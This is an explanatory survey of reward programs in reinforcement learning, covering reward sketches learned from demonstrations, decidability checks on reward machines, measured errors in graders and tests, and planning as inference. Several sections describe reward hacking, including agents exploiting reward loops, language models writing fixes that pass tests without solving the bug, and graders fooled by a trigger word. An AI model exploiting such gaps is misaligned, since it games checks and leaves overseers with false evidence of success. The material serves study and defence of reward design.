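In principle, step 4 needs runs from an agent trained on each of the 16 candidate programs. Training all of these agents would be far too slow, so the algorithm reuses the current agent's runs and gives each run a higher weight if the candidate program makes it more probable than the agent's policy does. It also counts events only once per run, since the counts don't depend on the hole values.

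The demonstrations can expose a loophole even without a constraint. If the agent starts to juggle the key, its runs stop looking like the expert's, and this mismatch can shift the Gaussian toward other values.

### Three mazes

Zhou and Li tested the method on three MiniGrid tasks in which the agent sees at most the 7 × 7 squares in front of it. In *KeyCorridor*, the agent must search several rooms for a key and then fetch a ball from a locked room. *ObstructedMaze* has more locked doors, with balls in front of them and the keys inside boxes.

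| Task | Demonstrations needed | Learned in | Reused in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Key | 1 | 8 × 8 grid | 16 × 16 grid |
| KeyCorridor | 1 | small corridor | 10 × 10 and 16 × 16 grids |
| ObstructedMaze | about 6 | 2 rooms | up to 9 rooms |

The main runs used ten demonstrations. On all three tasks, agents needed fewer steps to reach high returns than agents trained on the default reward, which they receive only for finishing the task. On the first two tasks, a single demonstration worked just as well. On ObstructedMaze, six were enough, but performance dropped sharply with fewer.

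GAIL and GAN-GCL, which learn from demonstrations with neural networks alone, failed on Door Key and KeyCorridor. Neither had a sketch, though, and the sketches contain a great deal of human knowledge. The KeyCorridor sketch keeps a list of opened doors and stops rewarding new ones once the total reward for opening doors equals the reward for finding the key.

The ObstructedMaze sketch changes rewards it has already assigned. When the agent unlocks a door, the program sets all rewards since the previous unlocking to zero. It then rewards the steps that turned out to matter, such as opening the box that held the right key and moving the ball that blocked this door. An ordinary reward machine can't do this, because it emits each reward immediately and never changes it. The learner has to wait until a reward is final before using it.

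The learned programs also worked in larger mazes, where new agents trained from scratch with them again learned faster than with the default reward. The programs transfer because they refer to events such as "unlock door" rather than to particular squares. The KeyCorridor program gives rewards for only a limited number of doors, so Zhou and Li expect it to transfer only if the number of doors doesn't change too much.

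To test how much the learned numbers contribute, Zhou and Li also filled the holes with random values that satisfied the constraints, three times per task. In the large Door Key grid, all three random versions beat the default reward, though the learned values did best. In KeyCorridor, all three were slower than the default reward. In the nine-room maze, they did well early on and then got worse. A good sketch with constraints is therefore enough for the easiest task, but the choice of numbers matters for the harder ones.

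Removing constraints also worsened the results. On Door Key, the agent then learned only about as fast as with the default reward. On KeyCorridor, Zhou and Li kept only constraints on the sign of each hole, such as "this must be a penalty". The agent still learned faster than with the default reward, but less steadily than with the full constraints.

### Counting inside a reward machine

*A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Zhou and Li, 2022) moved the holes into an automaton. In a symbolic reward machine, the condition on a transition can count events in the trajectory, and the transition's reward can be a hole or a formula.

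In an experiment on KeyCorridor, agents trained on a plain reward machine with one set of hand-picked rewards achieved nothing in 5 million steps. When Zhou and Li added counts to the machine's conditions and kept the same rewards, the agents began to learn. Adjusting two of the numbers by hand improved the results, and learning all of them from demonstrations worked best. The plain machine was only one possible design, and a larger one might have worked.

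The new learning method needed only one demonstration in all three mazes, including ObstructedMaze. Without constraints, it failed on both harder tasks. Constraints on signs alone gave about the same final performance as the full set, and on KeyCorridor the agent reached that level faster. The extra constraints, which compare one hole with another, had apparently excluded some good values. An author should therefore include constraints that close a known loophole but be more cautious with those that only express a guess about which event deserves more reward.

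### What the holes cannot fix

Filling holes can't make up for an event that the sketch leaves out. Suppose the second room contains lava, but the door-key sketch has no hole for it. The expert walks around the lava and the agent walks into it, so the discriminator can easily distinguish them, but no choice of the sketch's five numbers penalizes stepping on lava.

The same limit applies to reward code written by language models, which is now common. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a 2026 survey, warns that such code can be precise and still miss the intended behavior if the available variables don't capture what matters.

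The method also relies on good demonstrations, because it treats whatever the expert does as nearly optimal. If the expert keeps dropping the key by accident, the method infers that dropping it carries only a small penalty. Zhou and Li acknowledge that even with a perfect expert, there may be no hole values that explain the demonstrations exactly. In that case, the algorithm uses the closest match it finds.

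### Sketches written by a language model

Writing the sketch still takes human effort. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write it. Their system, FLORA, learns a reward program for a robot arm from five demonstrations. It tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target in camera images and uses their motion as input, so it doesn't need exact positions from a simulator.

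The language model proposes programs with provisional numbers. A numerical search tunes the numbers on three of the demonstrations, and the other two test whether the program also fits runs it was not tuned on. A program does well if it identifies the current stage of the task and its output rises steadily during a demonstration. The language model uses the results to revise the best candidates. This search requires no agent training, whereas Zhou and Li's method trains an agent throughout.

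FLORA uses the program's output as a potential and rewards the agent for changes in it, so nobody has to write a constraint against picking up and dropping an object.

On a real robot arm, agents trained with FLORA for 20 minutes opened a box and inserted a peg in all 20 attempts at each task. Agents trained with ReWiND, a reward model based on neural networks, opened the box in 8 attempts and inserted the peg in 5. After an hour of training, FLORA's agent unscrewed a light bulb in 9 of 20 attempts, while ReWiND's never did. The learned box-opening program also transferred to two new boxes, which agents trained on it for 30 minutes opened in 18 and 17 of 20 attempts. ReWiND's agents failed every time.

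To test whether the program itself helps, Xu and colleagues replaced it with a neural network trained on the same tracked points. The network followed the progress of successful runs slightly better than the program, but was worse at ranking successful, partly successful and random runs. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.60 with the correct order, compared with 0.80 for the program. An agent in training produces mostly failures, so ranking them correctly is probably more useful than following the progress of successful runs.

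When rewards are based on potentials, an agent that carries an object almost to the goal and then drops it ends at a low potential, so it earns about the same total reward as if it had never picked the object up. FLORA adds bonuses for the highest level of progress reached, which a later failure doesn't take away. Xu and colleagues prove that the bonuses leave the best policy unchanged, but the proof covers runs that never end, where discounting shrinks any lasting difference to nothing. If a run stops after a fixed number of steps and the designer doesn't reset the potential to zero at the end, the agent keeps the bonuses, and a policy that always gets most of the way could outscore one that sometimes finishes the task.

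## What can be checked about a reward program before training

A reward program can count boxes, record which doors the agent has opened and revise rewards it has already given. This flexibility makes it harder for the program's author to predict which behavior it will reward. Software can answer several important questions about a reward before training begins if the reward is a finite automaton, but no software can answer them for every possible program.

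### What a finite automaton makes decidable

A reward machine is a graph with machine states as vertices and transitions as edges. Software can check whether any sequence of events earns the final reward by searching for a path from the start state to the transition that gives it. If a mistyped event leaves no transition out of "has key", the search detects this in a fraction of a second.

Software can also decide whether two machines always give the same rewards. Suppose two people write machines for the key-and-door task, one with five states and the other with seven. The software feeds both machines the same events and tracks the pair of states they are in. There are at most 35 pairs, so it can visit every reachable one and look for an event on which the rewards differ. If there is no such event, the machines give the same rewards for every history. If there is one, the sequence of events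 up to and including it is an example of a history on which the rewards differ.

These answers concern sequences of events, some of which the environment may not allow. For example, a path through the graph might have the agent reach the goal while the door is still locked. If the environment is finite and known, the software can exclude impossible paths by searching pairs of world state and machine state instead.

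### A checkpoint that pays on every lap

The third question is whether a loop pays forever. Suppose a racing game pays 3 for passing a checkpoint on each lap and 10 for reaching a goal, which ends the run:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| lap started | checkpoint | checkpoint passed | 3 |
| checkpoint passed | start line | lap started | 0 |
| either of the above | goal | finished | 10 |

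The first two transitions form a cycle that gives a reward of 3. Ten laps give 30, so without discounting, the agent gets more reward by continuing to drive than by finishing.

The Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm finds such cycles. It flips the sign of every reward, so that the route with the highest total reward becomes the shortest. It then computes the shortest distance from the start to each state, allowing one more transition in each round. With three states, a route that never repeats a state has at most two transitions. If a third round still shortens some distance, the graph must contain a cycle with a positive total reward.

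| Round | lap started | checkpoint passed | finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | −10 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | −13 |
| 3 | −3 | −6 | −13 |

The distance to "checkpoint passed" falls from −3 to −6 in the third round, which shows that there is a loop. The running time grows with the number of states times the number of transitions, so checking even a machine with thousands of states takes little time.

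A positive cycle can be intentional. Toro Icarte and colleagues gave a simulated running robot a reward of 1,000 for every lap between two points, because running laps was the task. Discounting can also make a cycle harmless. If the agent can take a reward of 10 now, or take 3 now and face the same choice one lap later, another lap gives a higher return only if $3 + 10\gamma^k > 10$, where $k$ is the number of steps in a lap. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that holds for laps of up to 35 steps. The machine doesn't contain the length of a lap, so its author has to supply it.

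Potential-based shaping also produces harmless cycles. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute potentials from the machine's graph alone, treating each transition as an action the agent could choose. For a robot that must fetch coffee and take it to an office, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent receives a shaping reward of 0.09 for every step it spends without coffee. Waiting forever earns a discounted total of 0.9, but delivering the coffee earns the same 0.9 plus the discounted reward for the delivery, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. The algorithm would still flag this cycle, and a person would have to know why it is safe.

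### A reward that contains the halting problem

Now let the reward be ordinary code. Take any computer program M that needs no input, and define:

```python
def reward(trajectory):
    return 1 if halts_within(M, steps=len(trajectory)) else 0
```

This function runs M for at most as many steps as the trajectory is long, so every evaluation terminates. A trajectory can earn a reward only if M halts. If M halts after 5,000 steps, for example, every trajectory of at least that length earns 1.

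A checker that answered this question correctly for every reward program could therefore decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so the checker cannot exist. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

The same function shows that no algorithm can answer the other two questions for every reward program. It equals the constant reward 0 exactly when M never halts. It returns 1 on every step after M has halted, so an agent can collect unlimited undiscounted reward exactly when M halts. The agent's actions don't affect the reward, so the argument works even in an environment with one state and one action, whereas AutoSpec's undecidability argument needed a complicated environment.

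Software can still try longer and longer trajectories, and it will eventually find one that earns a reward, if any exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and the program's author can't tell whether to keep waiting.

Rice's theorem extends the halting result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. No algorithm can decide such a property for all programs, including those that never finish on some inputs. If every reward program is known to terminate, a few of these properties become decidable. For example, one can check whether a program returns a reward of 1 for a particular trajectory by running it, and testing depends on this. The theorem also does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop. Designers of restricted languages use this exception by limiting what an author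 can write so that software can predict what the program does.

### Real runs have a time limit

If the world is finite and every run stops after 100 steps, all these questions become decidable, because software can in principle try every run. But an agent with 10 actions has $10^{100}$ possible action sequences of that length. A computer that tried a billion of them per second would need about $10^{91}$ seconds, while the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old.

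With an automaton, the time limit helps much more, because software can merge histories. Two runs that reach the same world state and the same machine state at the same time can earn the same rewards from then on, so the software needs to examine only one. With 10,000 world states and four machine states, there are 40,000 pairs, and checking 10 actions from each pair at each of 100 steps takes 40 million operations. Merging isn't safe with an opaque program, because two runs that reach the same world state at the same time may still earn different rewards later.

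Bounded model checking translates the source code of the reward and the environment into one logical formula that covers all runs up to a chosen length. A solver then searches for a run with an unwanted property, such as earning more than 10 within 20 steps without reaching the goal. The solver can often rule out enormous numbers of runs at once, though the worst cases still take exponential time. If it finds no such run, longer runs could still have the property. For example, if an agent can gain 0.5 every two steps by picking up and dropping a key, it needs more than 40 steps to earn more than 10 this way, so the 20-step check would miss this loophole.

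### What the learner loses

An agent that can read the automaton also learns more from each step. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After every real step, CRM computes the reward and next machine state that the same step would have produced from each of the machine's states, and it passes all the results to the learner. With a five-state machine, one step in the world yields five experiences.

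Suppose the coffee robot enters the office without coffee. From this, an ordinary learner finds out only that going to the office is a poor way to get coffee. A learner using CRM also learns how to reach the office, which it will need to do once it has coffee. It can learn both because the machine's rules give the exact reward with or without coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that table-based Q-learning with CRM still converges to an optimal policy.

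In the lap task, the running robot completed about nine laps per run with CRM. Without it, the same learning algorithm was no better than random even after 30 million steps. CRM helped much less in a task with a single reward at the end of a chain of five points, where imagining a different machine state rarely turned an unrewarded step into a rewarded one. It also takes more computation, since the learner makes an update for every machine state.

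If the reward is opaque code, the learner can't compute what a step would have earned if the agent already had coffee. It would have to invent a history in which the agent fetched some, and nothing indicates which histories matter. An author can recover part of this ability by writing the reward as a function that takes a memory and an event and returns a new memory and a reward. The learner can then replay a step under any memory it has seen before. For the warehouse robot that must return as many boxes as it took, the memory would hold the number of boxes taken and the number returned.

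### The case for ordinary code

Undecidability rules out a checker that works for all programs, but a particular forty-line function may still be easy to understand. Programmers already know Python and have debuggers, code review and testing tools for it, while a new specification language starts with few of these. Code can also grade things that no finite automaton can. For example, a few lines of Python can test whether a submitted program sorts correctly by running it on a hundred lists.

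The labelling function that detects a reward machine's events is ordinary code or a neural network. A proof that the machine has no loop an agent could repeat to collect reward gives little assurance if the labelling function outputs "goal" in the wrong place.

Checking programs written by a language model can be accurate. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model wrote a separate checking program for each of several thousand mathematical statements. A person with graduate training independently judged 177 answers. By that person's judgment, the programs were right about 99 of the 101 answers they accepted and 74 of the 76 they rejected.

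### Between the automaton and the arbitrary program

Some extensions of automata remain partly checkable. If a designer adds a stack, software can still decide whether at least one sequence of events succeeds. But an automaton with two counters can carry out any computation, so the halting problem applies, and no software can decide this for every such automaton.

Constraints on a program's reward values can rule out some of the positive cycles that a graph algorithm would detect. For example, Zhou and Li require the rewards for picking up and dropping a key to sum to zero or less, which in effect forbids one such cycle. If an automaton's rewards are left blank, software could list its cycles and generate these constraints automatically.

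A restricted language also makes automatic warnings easier. Software by Davidson and colleagues detects redundant expressions in a game program and uses recordings of people playing to estimate whether the program's conditions can be met. This is weaker than a proof, since a throw that nobody made in the recordings may still be possible. *SpecGuard* (2026) tries to prove that a task is broken before an agent runs on it, by translating both the task's specification and its tests into formal terms.

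Property-based testing works on any code. The programmer states a rule that should always hold, such as "dropping the key and picking it up again never raises the total", and software generates many inputs that might break it. A failure proves that the code breaks the rule, but a pass only means that the software found no counterexample.

### Measured errors in answer checkers

The best evidence on how often reward code is wrong comes from work on language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program called a verifier or grader scores each answer, usually by comparing it with a reference answer or running tests on it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of grader errors. Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that at least 99% of the answers they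 accept are right, but that they accept only 86–93% of the right answers, and only 35–58% on general science questions. It notes that even careful hand-written rules miss unusual forms of an answer, such as a time given in a different unit.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured such errors with a form of property-based testing. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a period. A grader that rejects such a rewrite is wrong by construction, so nobody has to label the data. Across 307,420 verdicts, the four graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. In one common configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

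Xin also tested answers that were wrong by exactly 1. One grader rejected all of them when the correct answer was below 10,000 but accepted all of them from 10,000 up, because it allowed a relative error of 0.0001, which is an error of 1 at 10,000. An author who tested this grader only on small numbers would have missed this problem.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, planted typical bugs in graders to see whether automatically generated answers would expose them. The buggy mathematics grader accepted 83% of the wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and a stricter numerical comparison reduced it to zero. The high rates reflect the planted bugs. In a small test of a real open-source grader, 10 of 60 wrong answers passed. In all 10, the correct value appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer. Whether accepting them was an error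 depends on what the task asked for.

### Measured errors in tests and environments

Tests of program code tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong solutions. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, studied 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that a fix must pass. A language model tried to write fixes that passed the tests without solving the problem, and Rajan compared each passing fix with the reference fix on further inputs. On 22.4% of the tasks, the tests accepted a fix that behaved differently from the reference. This rate depends on the model and what it can see, as well as on the tests. A stronger model raised it to 57.8%, or to 32.0% when the model couldn't see part of the reference.

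Some of these differences may be harmless. The rates fall to 8.2% for the first model and 21.8% for the stronger one if we count only differences on inputs that the bug report describes. The main figure was 28.6% in an earlier version of the study, but on three tasks the fix labeled wrong was the correct one.

Rajan also checked 873 solutions that had passed such tests and been used to train an open coding model. Of these, 19.4% differed from the reference on a case that the bug report describes, and another language model judged 6.9% to be wrong. A language model then wrote 105 new tests to close the gaps, but 61.9% of them failed on the correct solution, so using them for reward would have penalized correct behavior.

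Rajan took the correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks and corrupted them in known ways, such as rescaling them or replacing values with blanks. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, and the language-model attacks had missed all five. This kind of test takes little compute and needs no language model.

Environments built by language models have many defects. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 artificial websites for training agents and found an average of 12.4 defects per site, such as broken links and missing buttons. Only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible. Each site was stored as a graph of pages backed by a database, so software could check which pages were reachable and search for a short run that completed each task. After automatic repairs, 94.8% of the tasks were feasible.

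*RSI-Forge* (2026) turns research papers into training environments. Of the 180 environments that passed its final checks, 79% had first needed repair. A manual check of 20 environments in *ProbeAgent* (2026) found six with a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format, including one with a wrong answer. Because the sample is so small, the true rate of wrong answers could be below 1% or above 20%.

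### Which errors do damage

A grader's error rate is a poor guide to the harm it does. Let $\rho^+$ be the probability that a grader rewards a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the probability that it rejects a right one. If the errors are random, a right answer earns on average

$$1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

more than a wrong one. If the grader flips 40% of its verdicts, the difference is still 0.2, so learning continues in the right direction, only more slowly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of questions reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% without errors, although another model collapsed at 30%.

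Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much worse. In another experiment, the grader wrongly rewarded any answer that contained a certain word, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the error occurred only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to program, using either about three original tests per task or about 105 automatically generated ones. In the main experiment, the original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 percentage points, but the two groups of models ended only 0.2 points apart on new tasks. The models seem to have kept making their existing mistakes rather than learning to seek out gaps in the tests. The runs were short, and larger models might behave differently.

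Zhang could also predict where the weak tests would reward wrong code. Before training, the model wrote 16 solutions for each task, and Zhang counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of code that the weak tests later rewarded but the strong tests rejected. A closer review found that only about half of that code was actually wrong, because the strong tests also had faults.

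Runtime monitoring is used to find errors that the earlier checks miss. For *Avalon-M1* (2026), a training project with 147 environments, the developers searched the logs of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days. They checked simple invariants: a session must not have two final results, and a reward must be a finite number. They also looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant that a constant answer was earning it, and reconstructed what the agent had done in the three best sessions in each environment. These checks are decidable because they concern only runs that have already happened, but by then the agent may have learned from the faulty reward.

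## Tasks as probabilistic programs, solved by inference

A reward program scores a run that an agent has already produced. A probabilistic program can instead describe the whole run, including the world, the agent's choices and the condition for success, so that general-purpose software can work out which actions fit that description.

A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that can also draw random values and impose conditions on them. An inference engine computes the probability of each result, given that the conditions hold. For example, if a program tosses three coins, requires exactly two heads and returns the first coin, the result is heads with probability 2/3. The distribution over results is called the prior before conditioning and the posterior afterward.

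### The key and the door as a query

In pseudo-code, the key-and-door task looks like this:

```python
def key_and_door():
    state, plan = start_state(), []
    for step in range(40):
        action = draw(uniform(ACTIONS))       # the prior over actions
        state  = draw(world(state, action))   # simulate one step
        plan.append(action)
        condition(not state.on_lava)
        if state.at_goal:
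            return plan
    condition(False)                          # out of time

plans = infer(key_and_door)
```

The program doesn't mention the keys because the simulated door stays locked without a key. In the corridor task, where the agent must reach q and then p, an ordinary variable such as `been_to_q` records that the agent has reached q.

*Planning as inference* (Botvinick and Toussaint, 2012) describes the idea behind such programs. The agent assumes it will get the reward, then works backward to the actions that make this assumption most plausible.

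This program doesn't require anyone to guess bonuses or penalties, but its prior over actions affects the answer. With five equally likely actions, each extra step divides the prior probability of a particular plan by five. In a deterministic environment, the query therefore favors short plans, even though the program doesn't specify that preference.

### From success to reward

The `condition` statement only accepts or rejects a run. To grade runs, Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives every step a yes-or-no "optimality" variable $O_t$ with

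$$p(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = e^{r(s_t, a_t)}.$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so no reward can be positive. If all runs have the same length, subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward ensures this without changing the posterior.

Now condition on $O_t = 1$ at every step. By Bayes' rule, a trajectory's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that every step is optimal. The product of the exponentials is the exponential of the total reward, so with a uniform prior over actions,

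$$p(\tau \mid O_{1:T} = 1) \propto \Big[p(s_1) \prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\Big]\, e^{\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)}.$$

Zhou and Li's method for filling holes in reward sketches uses the same relationship. In a deterministic world with a fixed start, the part in brackets is the same for every possible trajectory, so the most probable trajectory is the one with the highest total reward.

Probabilistic languages usually provide this as a statement, `factor(r)`, which adds $r$ to the logarithm of a run's unnormalized probability. A failed `condition` is equivalent to `factor(-∞)`.

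With `factor`, the author must again choose numbers, and their overall scale now matters. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and an agent acting at random succeeds once in a million runs. A successful run then has only $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of a failed one, so the posterior still consists almost entirely of failures. For successful runs to make up half the posterior, the reward would have to be about 14. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, multiplying every reward by 14 doesn't change the best policy. Levine describes a common variant that makes the scale explicit by dividing the rewards by a temperature.

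Tolpin and Dobkin (2021) object to starting from rewards, so they state the agent's preferences as probability distributions and derive rewards from those distributions.

### A gamble with the luck included

In a world with chance events, conditioning on optimality can recommend bad actions. Suppose a safe action pays 1, while a risky one pays 3 or −5 with equal probability, for an average of −1. With a uniform prior, the posterior weights are

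$$\text{safe: } e^1 \approx 2.72, \qquad \text{risky: } \tfrac12\left(e^3 + e^{-5}\right) \approx 10.05.$$

The query therefore picks the risky action about 79% of the time. The agent wins in 99.97% of the risky runs in the posterior, because conditioning on success selects for lucky outcomes as well as for actions.

Rescaling the rewards doesn't solve this. Tripling them raises the probability of the risky action to 99.5%, and no positive scaling factor brings it below about 47%.

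Levine derives the general form of the error. Ordinary planning values an action at its reward plus the average value of the next state. Conditioning gives

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{V(s')}\right],$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. A single excellent outcome can dominate this average even if the other outcomes are terrible. In effect, the agent plans as if it could influence the world's chance events.

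### Holding the world fixed

Levine's repair lets inference change the policy but not the world. It uses variational inference, which approximates a distribution by the closest member of a restricted family. Here, the family contains only the trajectory distributions that some policy could produce under the world's true probabilities. Finding the closest one means maximizing

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[r(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right],$$

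where the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how random the policy $\pi$ is. The troublesome $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{V}]$ becomes the ordinary average $\mathbb{E}[V]$.

In the gamble, the weights are now $e^{1}$ and $e^{-1}$, so the agent takes the risky action about 12% of the time. It still takes this action sometimes because the objective rewards randomness. Tripling the rewards lowers the probability to 0.25%. A learner can estimate this objective from sampled runs without knowing the world's probabilities. Several practical algorithms are based on this approach, which is known as maximum entropy reinforcement learning.

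### A query inside a query

The online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, by Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, gets the same result by nesting one query inside another. For the gamble, the structure is:

```python
def choose():
    action = draw(uniform(["safe", "risky"]))
    outcomes = infer(lambda: payoff(action))   # nothing conditioned here
    factor(mean(outcomes))
    return action
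```

The inner query simulates the outcomes with their true probabilities. The outer query receives only their mean payoff, so it can't select a lucky outcome. If the author wrote `factor(payoff(action))` instead, the result would again be 79%.

The book's example is choosing a restaurant. A bad meal is worth −10, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8. The Italian restaurant serves these with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the French one with 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The mean values are 3.2 and 5.3, so the nested program chooses the French restaurant 89% of the time. A program that applied `factor` to the individual meals would choose the Italian one 62% of the time, because it is four times as likely to serve a spectacular meal.

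Evans and colleagues want to infer people's preferences from their choices, so they use an agent that sometimes picks the worse option to model human error. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) proposes languages for this purpose, with forms such as "knows" and "wants" in place of general-purpose ones such as "if" and "while". These forms can be nested, as in "Alice knows that Bob wants...", and the language turns the result into a probabilistic model of the situation.

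### Inferring a policy instead of a run

Toussaint and Storkey (2006) had already avoided the gamble's problem in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*. They rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and use the result as the probability of a "reward" event, without an exponential. They treat the policy as an unknown parameter and look for the value that makes the event most probable. To include discounting, they draw the length $T$ of each run with probability $\gamma^T(1-\gamma)$ and allow the event only at the last step. The probability of the event is then $(1-\gamma)$ times the expected discounted return, so the policy that maximizes it also maximizes the expected return. In the gamble, the rescaled payoffs average 0.75 for the safe action and 0.5 for the risky one, so the best policy always plays safe.

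Their method alternates between inferring which actions led to reward and updating the policy to match. A single round isn't enough, as a variation on the key-and-door task shows. Suppose that after fetching key 1, the agent must choose among four moves, one of which always succeeds while the other three lead into lava. After fetching key 2, it succeeds half the time whatever it does. An agent that moves at random succeeds 25% of the time with key 1 and 50% with key 2, so the first round of inference gives key 1 a probability of only 1/3. But that round also teaches the agent the right move after key 1. Over the next three rounds, the probability of fetching key 1 rises to 50%, 67% and 80%, and then approaches 100%. In their experiments, Toussaint and Storkey used a greedier update, which switches immediately to the action that currently looks best and converges faster.

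*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) also infers policies, but it computes a whole distribution over them. Each policy's weight depends on its expected return, so a lucky run can't give a bad policy a high weight.

### Policies with learned parameters

A probabilistic program can describe the agent as well as the world. Van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2015), in *Black-Box Policy Search with Probabilistic Programs*, write policies as programs in the Anglican language and mark some random values as parameters to learn. Whenever the program reaches a random choice, it pauses and the inference engine supplies a value. Different runs may use different parameters, so the engine updates each parameter using only the runs in which that parameter appeared.

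One of their tasks is the Canadian traveler problem, in which an agent has to cross a road network where bad weather has closed some roads, and it discovers which ones only when it reaches them. The policy program performs a depth-first search, which keeps the agent from driving down the same road twice. The engine learns only which roads to try first. On networks of 20 and 50 junctions, the learned policies performed about as well as a simple rule that always takes the shortest route, assuming that every unseen road is open. That rule is already close to optimal, so learning had little room to improve.

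The learned policy did better in a version of Guess Who, where the agent had to identify one of 24 people by asking a fixed number of questions and each answer had a 10% chance of being wrong. The policy clearly beat both asking questions at random and always asking the question with the highest immediate value. In a third task, where a rover samples rocks, van de Meent and colleagues report only that the learned routes look sensible.

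The paper states that maximizing the average of $e^{\text{reward}}$ gives the same policy as maximizing the average reward. The gamble is a counterexample, since the first criterion favors the risky action and the second favors the safe one. The error does not affect the algorithm, because it resets the prior to the current policy before every update, and at that point it follows exactly the direction that raises the average reward.

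### Decisions in a logic program

Van den Broeck, Thon and colleagues (2010), in *DTProbLog*, add decisions and rewards to a probabilistic version of the logic language Prolog. The gamble takes eight lines:

```
0.5 :: lucky.
? :: risky.
win  :- risky, lucky.
loss :- risky, \+ lucky.
safe :- \+ risky.
utility(win, 3).
utility(loss, -5).
utility(safe, 1).
```

The first line defines a chance event, and the question mark indicates a decision. The symbol `:-` means "if" and `\+` means "not". The engine computes an expected reward of −1 if `risky` is true and 1 if it is false, so it chooses the safe action. It can't choose the outcome of the chance event, because the language separates decisions from chance events.

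Van den Broeck and colleagues apply the language to problems such as viral marketing, where a company chooses who receives an advertisement so that word of mouth earns the most profit. They report that their solvers, which compile the program into decision diagrams, were effective in experiments. Even 20 possible recipients give about a million strategies, so they also provide approximate solvers. Each strategy is a fixed set of decisions, whereas an agent in a grid world must react to what happens.

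### Not knowing the world

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) raises a different objection, which still applies after Levine's repair. A reinforcement learning agent usually doesn't know how its environment works, and the framework gives it no reason to find out.

In the simplest example, the agent repeatedly chooses among $N$ actions. One gives a reward of 1. Another gives either always 2 or always −2, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. The rest give slightly less than 1. The agent should try the unknown action once, because at worst it loses 3 compared with the best action, and at best it gains an extra 1 in every later round.

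An agent that follows the framework sees only that the unknown action has an average reward of 0 and the others about 1. With 100 actions and unscaled rewards, it tries the unknown action about once in 270 rounds. Scaling up the rewards to make its choices less random causes it to try the action even less often.

O'Donoghue and colleagues measured regret, which is how much less total reward an agent earns than one that knows the world from the start. The lowest possible average regret is 1.5. Thompson sampling, which draws a possible world from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true, has a regret of 2. Soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm from the framework, has a regret that grows at least in proportion to the number of actions.

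They repair the framework with an algorithm called K-learning. It averages $e^{\beta Q}$ over the agent's beliefs about the true value $Q$ of each action, where $\beta$ sets the scale. The same kind of optimistic average caused the trouble in the gamble, where the outcome is random each time and expecting to win never makes winning more likely. Here the optimism is useful because the unknown payoff is fixed, so an agent that expects the best tries the action once and learns its payoff. With 100 actions and $\beta = 5$, this formula gives the unknown action a probability of 43%, while soft Q-learning gives it less than 0.01%. In practice, K-learning adds a bonus that shrinks each time the agent tries an action, and its regret on this problem is at most 2.2.

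A harder test was DeepSea, a grid in which the agent falls one row per step and moves left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, which the agent reaches only by moving right every time. With 20 rows, an agent moving at random would reach it about once in a million runs. K-learning and Thompson sampling performed well as the grid grew, but soft Q-learning did not. The same was true when the algorithms used neural networks.

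The objection doesn't affect planning in a known world, which is the problem Toussaint and Storkey set out to solve. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms from the framework are easy to implement and can perform extremely well where exploration isn't the main difficulty. Extending K-learning to large problems was an open question when they wrote.

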